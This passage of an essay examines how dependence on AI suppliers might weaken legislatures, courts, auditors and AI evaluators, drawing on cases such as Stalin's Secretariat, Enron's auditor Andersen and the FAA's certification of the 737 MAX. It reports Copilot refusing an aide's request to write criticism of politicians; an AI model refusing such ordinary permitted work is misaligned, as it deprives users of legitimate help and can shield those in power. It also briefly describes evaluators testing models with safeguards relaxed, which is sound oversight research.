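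Hoover and Montesinos had to tap telephones to learn their clients' secrets. Officials who ask an AI system for help may type their secrets into it, and some of those who control such systems will be able to read them, although a company caught using this information would frighten its other customers. Montesinos's monthly payments are an even closer parallel, because the people he paid could lose the money in any month, just as a subscriber can lose access to an AI model.

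Dependence on a single supplier is less common in AI than it was in these cases. A Soviet official who wanted a better post had to deal with Stalin's apparatus, but an agency can still choose among several AI models.

The head of an AI company would also lack much of what these men relied on. Stalin, Moses, Hoover and Montesinos all held public posts, and three of them could call on police or soldiers. When Montesinos couldn't buy Ivcher's cooperation, he could use the Interior Ministry and a court against him. A company can refuse to serve a critic but can't take away his citizenship. Cosimo, a private banker with no lasting office, most resembles a company head, and even he needed armed supporters and a government willing to exile his enemies.

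These cases give much more reason to fear a president who controls AI than a company's chief executive who does, because a head of government already holds office and commands police.

Secrecy is another difference. Montesinos had to hide his payments because bribery is a crime, and the tapes he kept to control others eventually ruined him. Selling access to a model is legal, and an auditor can read the contract, so gross favouritism is easier to detect than a secret cash payment. But an official who goes easy on a supplier because she values its product may have committed no crime and left no evidence that could leak.

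### The problem of selected cases

These five people are famous because they became powerful, so their stories can't show how often control of a vital resource leads to power. Suppose 200 people control something that officials badly need, and five of them become as powerful as Moses. A historian who studied only those five would find that control led to power every time, when the true rate was 2.5%. Cases in which control didn't lead to power are therefore at least as informative.

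According to Souvarine, several party secretaries before Stalin did the job without encroaching on the Central Committee. Nikolai Krestinsky is the best comparison because, like Stalin later, he also sat on the Politburo and on the Orgburo, the bureau that dealt with party organisation. Krestinsky sided with Trotsky against Lenin in a dispute over trade unions, and in March 1921 the party congress dropped him and both his fellow secretaries. He had been secretary for less than two years, but his short tenure mattered less than the fact that Lenin had a following of his own and did not depend on the Secretariat for it. Stalin had been General Secretary for less than two months when Lenin had his first stroke. How much power the office gave its holder depended on whether someone independent of it could still dismiss him.

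In the 1970s AT&T served about four-fifths of American telephones and carried much of the military's traffic. The Justice Department sued in 1974 to break it up. In 1981 the Defense Department, under Caspar Weinberger, pressed for the suit to be dropped, arguing that national security required a single network (Steve Coll, *The Deal of the Century*, 1986). The Defense Department depended on AT&T and took its side, much as the argument from dependence predicts. But William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, continued the case, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

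Baxter's lawyers needed telephones as much as anyone, but they did not need AT&T's goodwill, because the law made the company serve every customer at published rates. AT&T could not cut off a hostile prosecutor or offer a friendly one a better line. By contrast, Moses could choose which bank or builder got his business, and Montesinos could choose whom to pay.

This protection was incomplete. The government had sued AT&T once before, in 1949, to separate it from its manufacturing arm. The Defense Department intervened then too, and the 1956 settlement let the company keep its factories.

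## What dependence does to legislatures and courts

The law required AT&T to serve the prosecutors who were trying to break it up. AI companies have no such duty, so a legislature or court that uses their models has little protection beyond its contract. How much this matters depends on the four things an institution needs to act as a check: its own information, the capacity to use it, independence from the party it checks, and a sanction it can impose without seriously harming itself.

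### AI in legislatures

The US House of Representatives approved ChatGPT Plus for limited use in June 2023, but only after getting OpenAI to change its terms, the House official Clocker (2024) told a committee. The House banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 and adopted it a year later, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that by August 2026 House staff could also use Gemini and Claude, and about half of the chamber's 6,000 Copilot licences were in use. House rules forbid staff to give a chatbot constituents' personal information or let it finalise legislation. Nobody the newspaper asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone for breaking its rules.

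In March 2026, the Senate approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for official use (The New York Times, *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*). It has not approved AI agents such as Claude Code, which can work through a user's files without supervision, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026).

Some officials use AI to form opinions as well as to write. Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress and the executive branch, and 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026)). Many senior legislators say they hardly use AI. Digi24's *Cine vrea să reglementeze IA în Statele Unite* names among them Roger Wicker and James Risch, who chair the Senate's armed services and foreign relations committees.

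A survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, cited in McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome*, found that the share of state legislative staff who said they used AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, while the share of offices with a formal AI policy rose only from 20% to 23.5%. Actual use may be higher, since some staff may not want to admit to it.

The British officials who told Dunn that an act of parliament contained AI-written text had decided not to publicise this. They did not name the act, so outsiders cannot check whether the model supplied an important provision or a routine phrase. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters before its sponsor revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Legislators in both places could read and amend the text, but those who did not know that a model had been used could not ask how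 it might have affected the text.

### What a legislature would lose

Most of this use involves reliance but little dependence. Sydney Broome, a congressman's press secretary, told The Washington Post that AI saved her three or four hours a week, at most a tenth of a 40-hour week. If Anthropic cut off her office, she could use ChatGPT instead or spend a little longer on the phone. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has proposed stricter laws on technology companies, uses ChatGPT to look up demographic information and evidently does not feel obliged to treat those companies leniently.

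Legislators without staff would lose more if they could no longer use AI. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time aides and uses AI for policy research, speeches, constituents' emails and drafting laws. Kansas legislators also told reporters that they used chatbots because they were short of time; the state House voted on 113 bills in two days in February 2026 (Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026)). Such legislators may need AI badly, but they can still choose between suppliers.

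The House as an institution would find it harder to change supplier than Broome would. It already ran on Microsoft's software, which made Copilot an easy choice, and Microsoft trains House staff to use it. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that security reviews of new products often took more than a year. A supplier the House had not already approved would therefore be no help in an emergency. The House has approved products from four companies, which protects it better than a plan to find another supplier later would.

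Copilot's design also limits what staff can do with it. When one aide asked for help, Copilot replied that it could not write anything that criticised political parties or politicians. Criticising politicians is part of how members of Congress oversee a president. An aide can still write the criticism without Copilot, but an office that had cut its speechwriters and relied on Copilot alone might produce less of it. The restriction would then protect whoever was in power, whether or not Microsoft wanted to protect them.

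The House has kept some independence from the president in choosing AI. It has its own procurement office and list of approved products, and it still allowed Claude in August 2026, six months after Trump's order against it. The Senate's list left out Claude, but there is no evidence that the order was the reason.

Congress has less power to get information about the president's own use of AI. In October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, asked the White House for a briefing on Trump's use of chatbots, including its contracts with suppliers and record-keeping rules. They cited press reports that he had spent hours talking to Grok in December 2025 and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. As members of the minority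 party, they could request records but not compel anyone to hand them over.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own experts to judge what it heard about technology. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that answering to both parties gave the office a strong reason to stay neutral. An AI company has a commercial reason to avoid offending either party, but no such reason to be neutral about laws on AI.

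The office could contradict the executive on technical matters. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile defence programme. The next year the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who thought a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was so unlikely that the government should not base its policy on one. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, and the office refused.

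In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted to cut Congress's own budget stopped funding the office, which then had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still exists on paper. A legislature can therefore lose the capacity to use its powers while the law stays the same. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, Congress reduced its own chance of being informed, long before it had AI advisers and without any company making it dependent on its products.

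Other bodies have taken over some of the office's work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, set up a technology assessment team in 2019, and the Congressional Research Service advises members on policy. But Wilson told the subcommittee that the research service has a backlog of thousands of unsummarised bills. She asked for $1 million for a new House office, starting with six people, that would teach staff to use AI products. It would not replace the 140 people who used to study how such products might affect the country.

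### From legislation to contracts

Goodwin and Salem argue that when a government runs on AI, the main policy question becomes how officials set up and use the systems, which they decide largely through procurement. When an American agency makes a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to the important ones. Career civil servants do most of this work, and people affected by the regulation can challenge it in court. In procurement, political appointees can dominate contract negotiations, and the public has no comparable chance to comment.

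Suppose a benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a month and sends the 5% that its model rates most suspicious to investigators. If a manager raises that share to 10%, another 5,000 people a month face investigation. The agency might have had to consult the public before writing this change into a regulation, but the manager may treat it as a technical adjustment. The supplier might also make a similar change through an update without the manager noticing.

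Congress also loses a source of information if AI replaces civil servants. Goodwin and Salem point out that a career official's disclosure led to the inquiry into Trump's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, and then to his first impeachment. An official who sees an unlawful instruction can warn Congress. An AI system might refuse to carry it out if its developer had trained it to, but Congress could not count on learning about the instruction.

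The dispute over Claude is a weaker example of this shift than Goodwin and Salem suggest. Congress never voted on the terms that Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating, but the public would probably have had no right to comment even if the Pentagon had written its policy as a regulation. The Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public on regulations, exempts military functions. Goodwin and Salem's argument is stronger for benefits, immigration or tax.

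Congress can legislate on procurement when it wants to. In the defence bill for 2019, it restricted government purchases from certain Chinese companies, and agencies then wrote detailed regulations. If Congress leaves the terms of AI use to contracts, it may be because its members disagree or are slow rather than because they depend on the suppliers. Its inaction benefits cabinet secretaries as well as company executives, because both sides of a contract decide its terms.

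### Money and lobbying

AI companies might weaken a legislature with money, as other industries have. By 20 October, AI groups had spent about $78.5 million on congressional candidates in the 2026 elections, according to CNBC calculations reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigning but can't give money to candidates.

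| Spending in 2026 | Primaries | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, which favours lighter and uniform rules | About $26 million | About $8 million |
| Groups that favour stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

AI companies and their executives were on both sides. The donors to Leading the Future include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, while Anthropic has backed groups that want stronger safeguards. The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote a New York law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent $8.3 million against him in the Democratic primary, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost 39% to 35%.

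Money did not buy many victories in November. Two committees linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Elon Musk, who controls an AI developer, spent more than $445 million, over five times as much as all the AI groups in CNBC's count combined. About $205 million of that went to a Senate race in Texas, which his candidate lost (The Straits Times, *Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall*). Republicans in general did badly that year, so these defeats don't show that the money had no effect.

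Spending can also influence legislators who never face it. A member of Congress who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, even though his opponents can't prove that their $8.3 million defeated him. Her reluctance would resemble that of an official who fears losing an AI tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The Intercept*, Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI.

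Legislators can also come to depend on lobbyists. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafts and political advice that small staffs have no time to produce. A legislator who can do this work with AI needs lobbyists less. She may need the AI company more, but a chatbot helps opponents of the company's policies as readily as supporters, at least if nobody has slanted it.

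Researchers could try to separate the effects of money from those of dependence on AI. Wicker does not use AI, so losing a chatbot would not frighten him unless his staff relied on it, though a donor still could. If fear of losing AI affects votes, members whose offices use it heavily should be gentler with AI companies than members who face the same political spending but use it little. Researchers could start with POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan*, which identifies each office's AI subscriptions in the House's published accounts. These came to only $156,700 over the five quarters to March 2026, with about 72% going to OpenAI. The total leaves out the Copilot licences that the House bought centrally. Heavy users may also have liked AI companies before they subscribed.

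For now, money explains any weakness in Congress towards AI companies better than dependence does. The sums are large and documented, and lobbying influenced legislators long before they used chatbots. Money explains less of any weakness towards a president who controls an AI system, since members of his party already have other reasons not to oppose him.

### Judges who use AI

Judges have begun to consult AI in their work. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom published the exchange in a separate opinion, so anyone could criticise his questions and the answers. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) also gives examples from Colombia, Britain and India, and notes that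 judges may have no duty to disclose that they used AI.

Two American judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Julien Neals's opinion in New Jersey, which refused to dismiss a suit by a drug company's shareholders, contained invented quotations. Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi, which temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools, named people who were not parties to the case. Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges for an explanation and released their replies in October. An intern in Neals's office had broken the judge's rules by using ChatGPT, and a clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both offices had issued the drafts before completing their usual checks.

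These were failures of care, not signs of influence by the tools' owners. OpenAI had no apparent interest in the shareholders' suit, nor did Perplexity in Mississippi's schools. Random errors sometimes help one side and sometimes the other, but an owner's influence would push rulings in the same direction in cases the owner cared about. It would not need false statements, because a model could give more space to real precedents that favoured its owner. Lawyers can expose an invented quotation by looking it up, but they would find it much harder to prove that a judge had read a slanted summary.

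The concern is more serious when an AI company is a party, as in the lawsuits authors and newspapers have brought against OpenAI over its use of their work. A federal judge who owns even one share in a company must withdraw from its case, but no similar rule stops her from using its chatbot. The chatbot could influence her ruling in a way that a party's word processor wouldn't, because she can ask it which arguments are strongest.

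Courts are better protected than most institutions against dependence on a supplier. American federal judges hold office for life, Congress can't cut their pay, and they can still decide cases with books, databases and clerks, so they would have little to fear from a threat to withdraw a chatbot. The danger would grow if courts used AI to clear their backlogs and then let their staff shrink.

### Judges who review decisions made with AI

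A judge may have to decide whether an official used an AI system lawfully. She gets most of her information from the parties, so if neither can explain the system, she may be unable to judge it. Three cases about older statistical systems show that secrecy does not always prevent review.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its maker treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his own answers and criminal record, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court required future reports to carry warnings about the program's limits and said a score must not determine a sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson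 agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked.

Houston's school district used scores from a private company's program to decide which teachers to dismiss. The program estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district did not check the calculations, and the teachers' own expert could not reproduce them. In 2017, a federal judge held that the teachers might have been denied a fair process and let that part of their lawsuit go to trial. He accepted that the company could keep its trade secrets, but thought the remedy might then be to stop the district from basing dismissals on the scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

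The Dutch government built its own system, SyRI, which combined official records, such as those on work, benefits and housing, to find people who might be committing fraud. The government refused to reveal the risk model, partly because people might learn to evade it. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had to justify the intrusion, and the court could not verify the government's claims without knowing how the system worked.

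| Case | Who kept the system secret | Effect of the secrecy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, 2016 | The supplier | The defendant could check only the inputs | The sentence stood, with warnings for future cases |
| Houston teachers, 2017 | The supplier | Teachers could not verify their scores | The district settled and limited its use of the scores |
| SyRI, 2020 | The government | The state could not justify the intrusion | The court struck down the law behind the system |

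The two cases differ mainly in which side was harmed when nobody could explain the system. Loomis had to show that his sentence was unlawful, so the gaps in the evidence counted against him, whereas in the SyRI case in The Hague they counted against the government. A court can therefore review a secret system without understanding it, if the law lets the judge rule against whoever relies on the secret, whether a company or a government.

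Dependence may also have affected the outcomes. Wisconsin's judges were already receiving COMPAS scores, so a ruling against the program would have disrupted their own courts. The judges in Houston and The Hague did not use the systems they reviewed. But Loomis's case had other weaknesses, and nothing in the decision suggests that the judges feared the supplier. Three cases under different laws are too few to show whether dependence mattered.

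Publishing the details of a large language model would help judges less than publishing a scoring formula, because even the developer can't tell from the model's billions of numbers why it gave a particular answer. A judge would learn more from tests that showed how the model's advice changed when someone altered one fact in a case. She would need an expert to run the tests, and either the supplier's permission or an order requiring the supplier to cooperate.

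### More capacity for small staffs

AI might also make oversight easier. The House adopted it partly to keep up with the executive, since a committee that works by hand will struggle to examine agencies that use AI for thousands of tasks. Schneier and Sanders think it could help legislators listen to more constituents and turn their principles into legal language. They would rather a legislator do this with a trustworthy tool under her exclusive control than with help from a company's lobbyists.

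Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes in more detail how to make government "scrutable", or easier for its overseers and the public to understand. He argues that agencies need experts for complicated problems, but that their expertise makes their decisions hard for courts and Congress to understand. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during discussions of an air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts have often responded by checking whether an agency followed the right procedure, without judging whether its reasoning was sound.

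An American agency recently took three years to change one number in a rule on fine particles in the air, and it received 700,000 comments. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person nearly 12 years of full-time work. Caputo thinks a judge with a few clerks could test the agency's reasoning by using AI to search such a record, explain the science and identify the assumptions behind the decision.

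He proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI themselves:

1. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, versions, test results and monitoring.
2. A change to a system that amounted to changing a rule would require the same public process as changing the rule. The benefits agency's move from 5% to 10% might qualify.
3. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI systems against set standards, instead of deferring to their general expertise.

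These changes would give courts and legislators better information and let them use it with fewer staff. But the changes would also make judges rely on the auditors. If an agency chose an auditor who wanted its business, judges could defer to a poor audit instead of to a confused agency.

An AI system that gives a legislature or court more capacity strengthens its oversight only if that body can choose, test and replace the system without asking the party it oversees. Schneier and Sanders would accept independent judges choosing their own tools, but worry about one big company's product becoming dominant in the courts. They also mention that the French government produced its own model to help parliament consider amendments. This may free legislators from relying on a foreign company, but it leaves them relying on the government they are supposed to oversee.

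Cost may make these conditions hard to meet. Wilson asked for $650,000 so that eight agencies that support Congress could each compare at least two AI products before committing. That is a small sum for a national legislature, but many state legislatures would struggle to test even one product properly.

### Whether a legislature or court has given way

None of the reporting described here on Congress, the state legislatures or Westminster shows a legislature dropping an inquiry or softening a law because it feared losing an AI system. The two withdrawn rulings and the three cases about secret systems don't show a court changing a ruling for that reason either. Without such evidence, they don't show that dependence weakened either institution. *Loomis* comes closest, because the court accepted a supplier's secrecy about a program that its own judges used, but it gave other reasons that were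 enough to explain the result.

Several events suggest that legislatures and courts can still act independently of AI companies and the president. The House made OpenAI change its terms, banned Copilot for a time and kept Claude when the president wanted agencies to remove it. Judge Lin ruled against the administration in the Anthropic case, and the appeals court later ruled against the company.

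These institutions still have good alternatives and have used AI for only a few years, so their conduct isn't evidence of how they would behave if they depended on a single supplier. Trouble may appear first in a state legislature such as South Dakota's, where members have no full-time staff. If many of them used AI as heavily as Hulse does, they might find it hard to work without AI, even as they vote on laws to regulate it.

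## What dependence does to inspectorates and auditors

Legislatures and courts usually act on facts that someone else has found. An auditor reads the accounts or an inspector tests the aircraft, and a committee or judge decides what to do about the result. Auditors and inspectors often work closely for years with the organisations they examine, and many can't do their work without those organisations' data, staff or money.

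### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the process by which regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore offer three things:

1. An account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
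2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The public interest is hard to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging it by the aims of laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works poorly where a legislature has not yet decided what it wants, as with much of AI.

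Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture too easily, so they set a strict standard for it. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. His letter shows only what one lawyer predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a new agency, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without wiping them out. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

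Research on AI sometimes uses a looser test for capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. One of the two most frequent categories is influence over how people talk and think about AI. The count measures how often journalists describe companies using such methods. Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that a particular rule changed as a result, which the count doesn't provide.

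Their definition of capture also requires intent, which excludes much of what the argument from dependence predicts. If an inspector drops a finding because she fears losing an AI tool, and the supplier neither asked her to nor knew about it, the public is worse served but this is not capture in their sense. A study that found no capture might therefore still have missed the effects of dependence. Their definition does extend easily to heads of government, because they accept that interests other than industry can capture a regulator.

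### Tirole's model of a supervisor

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the economist Jean Tirole explains why someone paid to report on others may protect them instead. He describes a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, for a factory owner who can't judge quality herself. A supervisor checks a sample and reports to the owner.

If the owner could see every payment between the supervisor and the worker, she could pay the supervisor a fixed salary, so that he gained nothing by lying, and reward the worker according to the supervisor's reports. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, both do better when the supervisor hides faults and they share the gain. In this extreme case, the supervisor's reports are worthless and the owner would not hire him. He would still be of some use if she later learned something about quality, for instance from customers' complaints,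 and could base his pay on it.

Most of these hidden rewards are not money, because the owner might discover a payment and use it as evidence. Tirole's examples include workers who keep the peace for a lenient foreman and defence contractors who hire the civil servants they used to deal with. A contractor can say it hired the official for his talent. Tirole drew partly on Crozier's research in the French tobacco factories, where foremen tended to side with their workers and told their superiors little.

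Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, apply the idea to a regulator that reports to Congress on a firm. The regulator sometimes finds evidence about the firm's true costs, which it can hide but can't forge. Giving the regulator a benefit worth $1 costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. They assume that λ is positive, because bribes risk prosecution and an official would rather have cash than the same amount spent on entertaining him. If hiding the evidence is worth Δ to the firm, the most it can offer the regulator is

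Δ / (1 + λ)

Congress can keep the regulator honest by making an honest report worth at least as much to the regulator as the firm's favours. Congress has to pay more when those favours cost the firm less.

An AI company can probably do favours cheaply for an inspectorate that needs its tools. Suppose it spends $20,000 on computing to give the inspectorate better access, which the inspectorate values at $100,000. Each $1 of benefit to the office then costs the company 20 cents. An inspector doesn't receive that benefit personally, so suppose she values $1 for her office as much as 10 cents for herself. The company then spends $2 for every $1 of benefit to her personally. If a cash bribe would cost it $5 for the same benefit, after allowing for the risk of prosecution, providing better access is cheaper than bribing her.

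| Favour | Cost of $1 of benefit to the inspector | Most the company can offer if $1 million is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bribe | $5 | $200,000 |
| Better AI access for her office | $2 | $500,000 |

These invented numbers illustrate why the inspector's need for the tool matters. If she had a good tool of her own, she would put little value on the company's, and the company would have to go back to offering bribes. Giving her better access is also legal and easy to justify. Threatening to withdraw access is even cheaper, because the company spends nothing if she gives way.

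Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. An evaluator who agrees not to test an AI model for a certain danger has no unwelcome result to hide, and the agreement can pass for an ordinary decision about the scope of the work.

### Andersen and Enron

The energy company Enron used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits, and it collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. U.S. Senate investigators reported in July 2002 that Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen's consultants had helped design some of the deals that its auditors then had to judge.

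Andersen's explanation was negligence, or something milder. Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001) reports that the firm admitted to "honest errors" before a congressional committee and said its professional judgement about one partnership had turned out to be wrong. A careless auditor would have made the same mistakes for a client that paid very little.

Some of Andersen's staff had seen the problems with Enron's accounting. The U.S. Senate report describes "many misgivings" that they expressed internally while the firm went along with it. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work. Enron's directors said nobody from Andersen had told them of its concerns. A senator asked the chairman of the board's audit committee whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said no,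 and that auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

Andersen also had a financial reason to keep quiet. At a meeting in February 2001, it decided to keep Enron as a client, estimating that the fees could reach $100 million a year and that it could manage the risks, according to Fox News (2015). Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that money had made the firm less vigilant, CFO reported. Enron's fees came to little more than half of 1% of the roughly $9.3 billion Andersen earned worldwide in 2001, which supports his claim for the firm as a whole, but the partners who ran the Enron account had much more to lose than the firm did.

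Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) in January that there was not yet enough information to tell whether the fees had affected Andersen's judgement. Later evidence makes negligence alone an unlikely explanation, because Andersen's auditors wrote down their misgivings and the firm moved a critic at the client's request. The auditors might still have misjudged how serious the problems were. Dependence explains Andersen's silence better than ignorance does, although nobody can know what the firm would have done for a fee of $1 million.

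The accounting firms' influence on their own regulator comes closer to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to limit the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audited. Multinational Monitor's *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?* says the firms lobbied senators to threaten the commission's funding. The commission settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. The magazine campaigned against corporate power, and spokesmen for two of the senators disputed that the senators had opposed the rule. If the account is right, it shows action, intent and a shift in policy. The firms could put pressure on the commission without it depending on them, because it depended on Congress for money.

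### The FAA and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe, with substantial help from Boeing. Under a programme required by Congress, the FAA delegates some certification tasks to manufacturers, whose employees carry them out.

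The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 Max and blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the finding of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the report's other themes included the conflict of interest facing Boeing employees who did certification work and Boeing's undue influence over the FAA's decisions.

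At least three explanations compete with dependence here. One is that Boeing deceived the FAA. Good Morning America reported the committee's finding that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, so the FAA scrutinized it less. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software. The FAA may also have been negligent, if its staff could have asked better questions and did not. Finally, the rules may have been inadequate. Good Morning America quotes the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying the aircraft was "compliant and not safe", so even a diligent inspector applying the rules might have passed it.

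The deception was easier because the FAA relied on Boeing for both information about the aircraft and people to assess it, which left it few ways to notice that something was missing. A regulator with more engineers of its own could still have been misled, but probably less easily.

Not everyone blames delegation. An outside panel of safety experts judged the certification process effective and opposed any attempt to "systematically dismantle" it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation cites FAA figures showing that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. The FAA was delegating work to manufacturers for much of that time. Other improvements may have caused the fall, but the figures make it hard to argue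 that delegation always ruins oversight.

An AI evaluator could fail as either Andersen or the FAA did. Andersen knew about problems and kept them to itself because it wanted its client's money. The FAA mostly did not find out about problems, because it relied on the manufacturer's information and staff.

### What AI evaluators need from the companies

Governments and non-profit organisations already test frontier models. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, without legal power to demand access to models. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Private evaluators include METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour.

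Evaluators need access to a model before its release if their findings are to influence the company's decision to release it. They may also need a version with its safeguards switched off. In Anthropic's test of its access tiers, the same model completed no hacking attempts with the safeguards in place and most of them once the company relaxed the safeguards. An evaluator who could test only the public version would have learned that the safeguards worked during the test, but almost nothing about what the model could do if someone got past them.

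Evaluators also need computing power. If an evaluator gives a model 500 tasks, lets it try each one 20 times and pays $15 per attempt, a single round of tests costs $150,000. A company can remove this cost by offering free credits, but the evaluator then depends on credits the company can withdraw. Evaluators need permission to publish as well, because they learn confidential details during their work. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it before publication. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers could not tell what an unreviewed report would have contained.

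These arrangements leave developers with a lot of control over outside assessments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most of these assessments use only public information and products. When developers share more, it is usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. In Bac and Kucuksenel's terms, control over scope is the most worrying because it can prevent a finding from being made.

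Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. By this measure, AI evaluators are more exposed to the FAA's problem than to Andersen's. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from a larger market for audits. Their description of the present limits is still credible, since it reflects poorly on their own work.

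### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Enron chose and paid its auditor, Andersen, and AI companies could do the same with theirs. If Görgen is right about the White House accord, an auditor with bad news about an AI company would have to report it to the board that hired the auditor. That might be enough if the board wants to know about problems. But Enron's directors had regular chances to speak to Andersen without management present and learned nothing of its concerns.

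A law that made audits compulsory would give auditors more business without making them independent if companies could still choose and drop their auditors. A public register could keep out incompetent or disreputable firms, but Andersen would have qualified for almost any register in 2000. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to AI companies and want standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

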